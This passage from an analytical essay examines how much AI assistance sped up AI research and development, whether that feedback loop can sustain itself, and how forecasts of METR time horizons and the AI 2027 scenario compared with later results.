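Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5x would double the speed of research and development, whereas Cotra's figure is 10x. Most of the difference arises because Kwa's figure is for doubling progress in methods, while Cotra's is for doubling overall progress, including the part that comes from training computation. Kwa uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45, and 3.5^0.55 is about 2. With the same exponents, Cotra's 2.5x to 3x for methods requires an uplift of 5.3x to 7.4x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

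If we run Cotra's calculation forwards, an uplift of 2.8x makes methods improve 1.7 times as fast, which raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The code records from the second quarter of 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI sped up Anthropic's progress, but they fall well short of showing that AI doubled it. The uplift could have risen by October, when METR made its estimate.

### Could larger inputs explain the acceleration?

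These calculations assume that compute for experiments continued on its earlier trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026). After accounting for this, he estimates that AI contributed less than 50% of the acceleration.

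An example using Greenblatt's exponents shows how the share can fall so far. Suppose AI makes labour 2.5 times as productive, and the company also gives its researchers 2.5 times as much experiment compute. Methods then improve 2.5 times as fast. With the labour uplift alone, the pace would have been 2.5^0.55, or 1.66x. That is 0.66 of the total increase of 1.5, so AI seems to account for 44%. But if we start from the full 2.5x and remove AI's contribution, the pace drops to 2.5^0.45, or 1.51x, and AI seems to account for 66%. Both calculations are correct, because the inputs multiply each other and their shares depend on which we add first.

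If the company bought the extra computers only because AI had made its researchers faster, the computers' contribution could also count as an indirect effect of AI. Tadepalli's objection is therefore strongest as a correction to the estimated labour uplift. In the example, a 2.5x labour uplift is enough with the extra computers, but 5.3x would have been needed without them. Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from the company's incentives, so its actual spending on experiments would be a better test.

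The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader argument of this kind. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. Higher spending and AI assistance are hard to separate in company accounts because the cost of running AI agents is part of research spending. The distinction matters for future progress because a company can't raise its spending faster than its income forever.

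### When does the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off a self-sustaining loop. Such a loop requires each improvement in methods to raise researchers' productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose each doubling of A, the gains from methods, multiplies labour uplift by a and the labour needed to keep the same pace by d. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and hiring and computing power are held constant, each doubling multiplies the pace of progress in methods by √(a/d).

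| Growth in uplift per doubling (a) | Growth in difficulty per doubling (d) | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2x | 18% shorter |
| 2x | 2x | Unchanged |
| 1.5x | 2x | 15% longer |

The loop sustains itself if a equals d and accelerates if a is larger. If a is smaller, the loop fades unless people keep adding computers or staff. Those inputs are still growing quickly. Kwa estimates that computing power grows 3x a year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that multiplies total research input by 1.6 each year even if labour stays the same. Progress could therefore keep accelerating for some time even if a is smaller than d.

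Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Two months later, METR found that AI was the main cause of a doubled pace. Both can be true, because METR estimated how much AI was helping in October, while whether the feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly that help grows compared with the difficulty of new ideas. METR did not find a significant bottleneck, which Zvi takes to mean that nothing clearly prevents further acceleration. But the analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't use it to estimate d.

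Naam argued from results instead. In a September 2026 essay asking where the "intelligence explosion" was, he read OpenAI's records as showing no improvement in its agents' success on real research tasks. If agents weren't getting better at research, a would be close to 1 and the loop couldn't sustain itself. OpenAI's November figures weaken this argument, because success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. A change in the mix of tasks may explain part of that rise. Naam's later point about the short 80% horizon is harder to answer, because agents that often fail still need people to check their work, which limits how far the uplift can grow.

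Anthropic's code output gives a rough idea of how the uplift has grown. Lines of code per person were 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's formula converts these into uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x, so the uplift rose by about 50% and then by under 20%. Lines of code are too crude a measure to establish that its growth slowed. Estimating *d* would also require records of how much labour and computing power each new improvement took, because even a precise series of uplifts would give only *a*.

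## How well have extrapolated trends predicted later results?

A correct forecast is better evidence about the pace of progress than an equally good fit to past results, because an analyst fitting a line to past results can choose the starting date, the curve and the models after seeing them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been the easiest measure to forecast, while forecasts of time horizons have done much worse. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the pace since 2024 at 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend from Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, gives 165 or 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. At the pace before 2024, the frontier would have reached only about 160, so this result is good evidence that the faster pace lasted.

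### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

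Each projection in the table starts at five hours and uses one of three doubling times. Seven months is the long-run trend, four months is roughly METR's original estimate for the period since 2024, and 3.5 months is the pace during 2025 alone.

| Doubling time | February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out | End of 2026, counting from January | End of 2026, counting from Opus 4.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
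| 7 months | 6.4 hours | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 7.7 hours | 40 hours | 49 hours |
| 3.5 months | 8.2 hours | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised that estimate slightly in case the faster trend was real. She also left out a month of progress by counting from January, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November.

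The February result could not show which doubling time was right, because the three predictions for that month differ by less than half a doubling and all lie inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and gave more weight to the hardest tasks in the suite, 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them in at least one of its runs, and four in every run.

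Later results suggest that she was right to revise. In the spring, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as Opus 4.5's did, its 50% horizon was about 43 hours, above the range she had given for December. A much steeper curve, like the one that fits OpenAI's workplace results for March, would still put the 50% horizon at 16 hours, the length the seven-month trend predicted for the end of the year.

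Cotra concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year instead of the previous seven, but Farmer and Lafond found that using up to 16 years of past data improved forecasts for other technologies. Old data help when the underlying rate is stable but mislead after the rate changes, and there is strong evidence that it changed in 2024. However, a few unusual models can dominate a short window of data.

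### Greenblatt's forecast after GPT-5

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt first overestimated the pace of progress and then underestimated it. In early 2025 he thought very fast progress was plausible that year, perhaps with horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years and to reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

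Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by progress at close to the old rate. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single release.

Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months later, and whether his forecast was right depends on which of METR's task suites we use.

| METR suite | GPT-5 | Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
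|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| TH1.1 | 3.6 hours | 5.5 hours | 5.3 hours |

His prediction was almost half a doubling too low on the original tasks and nearly exact on the revised ones. A few months of results can't settle a dispute about pace if changing the tasks shifts those results this much.

Over the longer period his forecast looks too slow. At METR's November 2026 pace of about 110 days per doubling, horizons would grow from GPT-5's original figure to two weeks of work about ten months earlier than he expected. He also gave only a 25% chance that by the start of 2028 AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He calculated that this would take a doubling every 96 days, which is not far from METR's estimate.

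### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI progress month by month, so its predictions can be compared with actual progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculates a multiplier for each numerical prediction, which is 1 if progress is on schedule and 0.5 if it is half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

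The individual predictions erred in both directions. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October, rather than in June as predicted.

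The overall grade of 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category first, then averaging across categories, so that the seven predictions about computing power don't dominate. A plain average of all 15 predictions is 75%.

METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Even the central trajectory steepens sharply, reaching about three weeks of work, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon was 4 hours in April, so reaching 120 would require a doubling every 1.8 months, twice as fast as METR measured in November. A trajectory that was on schedule in February could therefore still prove far too fast by December.

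In August the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario, estimating that progress was at 70–90% of the predicted pace, and used 75% as its working figure. The higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up, because the project had removed the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been far off.

The grades also measure the accuracy of the scenario, which differs slightly from the accuracy of each author's own forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI coder was 2030, later than both the scenario and the group's model.

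A wider group of forecasters made similar errors about 2025. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. It adds that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

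### A result the model gave less than 4%

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts toward slower progress during 2025, then toward faster progress in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reason for his revision was METR's switch to TH1.1.

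The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used the assessment to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. On this measure, AI progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

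An observation that was so unlikely under a model is strong evidence against the model, if the observation is correct. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x. The revision therefore depends heavily on an estimate whose supporting evidence is mostly redacted.

One of the new forecasts also has a weakness in its method. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and the median arrival date for a superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027. These futures are extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed, and the forecasters could not establish why it failed. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't use the full model, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

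### Three curves and when they separate

Forecasters who agree on the current doubling time can still disagree about what comes next, because several curves fit METR's past results about equally well. The steady exponential is the simplest. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that it still fitted well after many doublings, and that there was little evidence in the data for a more complex superexponential curve. A steady exponential also makes sense if the inputs to AI, such as computing power, keep growing at a constant rate.

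Superexponential growth could come from AI speeding up AI research, or from general skills that make each further doubling easier. Faster research should also accelerate progress on other measures, while general skills might shorten only the horizon's doubling time.

People who expect growth to level off point to inputs that can't keep growing so fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about TH1.1, estimates that horizons were growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 still equals growth of 10x a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, unless it was too recent to show in the average. A true S-curve would go beyond the predicted slowdown and flatten out completely. Greenblatt took the progress of 2025 as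 evidence that AI had not reached the top of such a curve soon after GPT-4.

The next table shows how slowly the predictions diverge. All three curves start at five hours with a doubling time of about four months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of work.

| Months from the start | S-curve | Steady exponential | Superexponential |
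|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 hours | 14 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 | 35 hours | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| 18 | 72 hours | 113 hours | 255 hours |
| 24 | 112 hours | 320 hours | 2,100 hours |

After a year, the highest and lowest curves are 0.6 doublings apart, which is about the typical error in a single model's horizon. After 18 months, which would be May 2027 counting from Opus 4.5, the gap is 1.8 doublings, large enough to detect with a few good measurements. By then, even the lowest curve is far above the 16 hours that TH1.1 can measure reliably, so telling the curves apart requires a task suite that covers weeks of work. A higher ceiling or a weaker superexponential effect would delay the separation.

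Greenblatt and Kokotajlo considered one part of this dispute, whether superexponential growth would make doublings average twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day trend, or one every 85 days, before AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt put the probability at 10% or 15% and estimated that Kokotajlo would say about 35%. METR's 110-day doubling time is faster than Greenblatt's trend but slower than 85 days.

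### Does skill at week-long tasks carry over to month-long ones?

The argument from general skills assumes that skill at tasks lasting weeks carries over to tasks lasting months. A reader of Todd's essay on AI acceleration gave up this view because of how software developers learn. A junior developer may be able to build a major feature over several weeks with little supervision, but is plainly not nearly as good as a senior developer at planning and guiding a project with a million lines of code.

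The objection shows that the skills don't carry over automatically, at least in people. A senior developer has to decide what to build and foresee which early choices will cause trouble a year later, and a few weeks of work give little practice at either. The skills could still become general at longer tasks. Greenblatt thinks this happens at tasks of a few months for people, and probably at longer ones for AI. If so, horizons would show no extra speed-up while they grow from one week of work to three months, which takes about 15 months at four months per doubling.

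Cotra gives another reason why longer tasks might stop getting harder, even for AI systems without the skills of a senior developer. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project splits fairly well, and a project that takes years of work almost has to be split. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, some could divide up a large project while others did the parts. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might take two months.

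Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of how long one person would. Suppose a team needs 16 hours for a task that takes one person 20, and 64 hours for a project that takes one person 500. If the time horizon of AI systems doubled every four months in team time, it would grow from 16 to 64 hours in eight months. In one-person time it would grow from 20 to 500 hours over the same period, doubling every 1.7 months on average. The one-person curve would look superexponential even though the doubling time in team time stayed constant.

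METR tries to leave out tasks that people could easily split up, so this effect should be weaker in its results than in a company's own projects. The few very long tasks that can't be split may also most need a senior developer's judgement.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether difficulty levels off for tasks that take weeks or months. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person that long. But these tasks were specified very precisely, so somebody had already done much of a senior developer's work. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty in METR's data rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes, with no sign of levelling off, but few of those tasks take more than a day. If difficulty does level off, models that succeed at week-long tasks should do almost as well at month-long ones, whereas if the junior-developer objection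 is right, their success rate will keep falling as tasks get longer.
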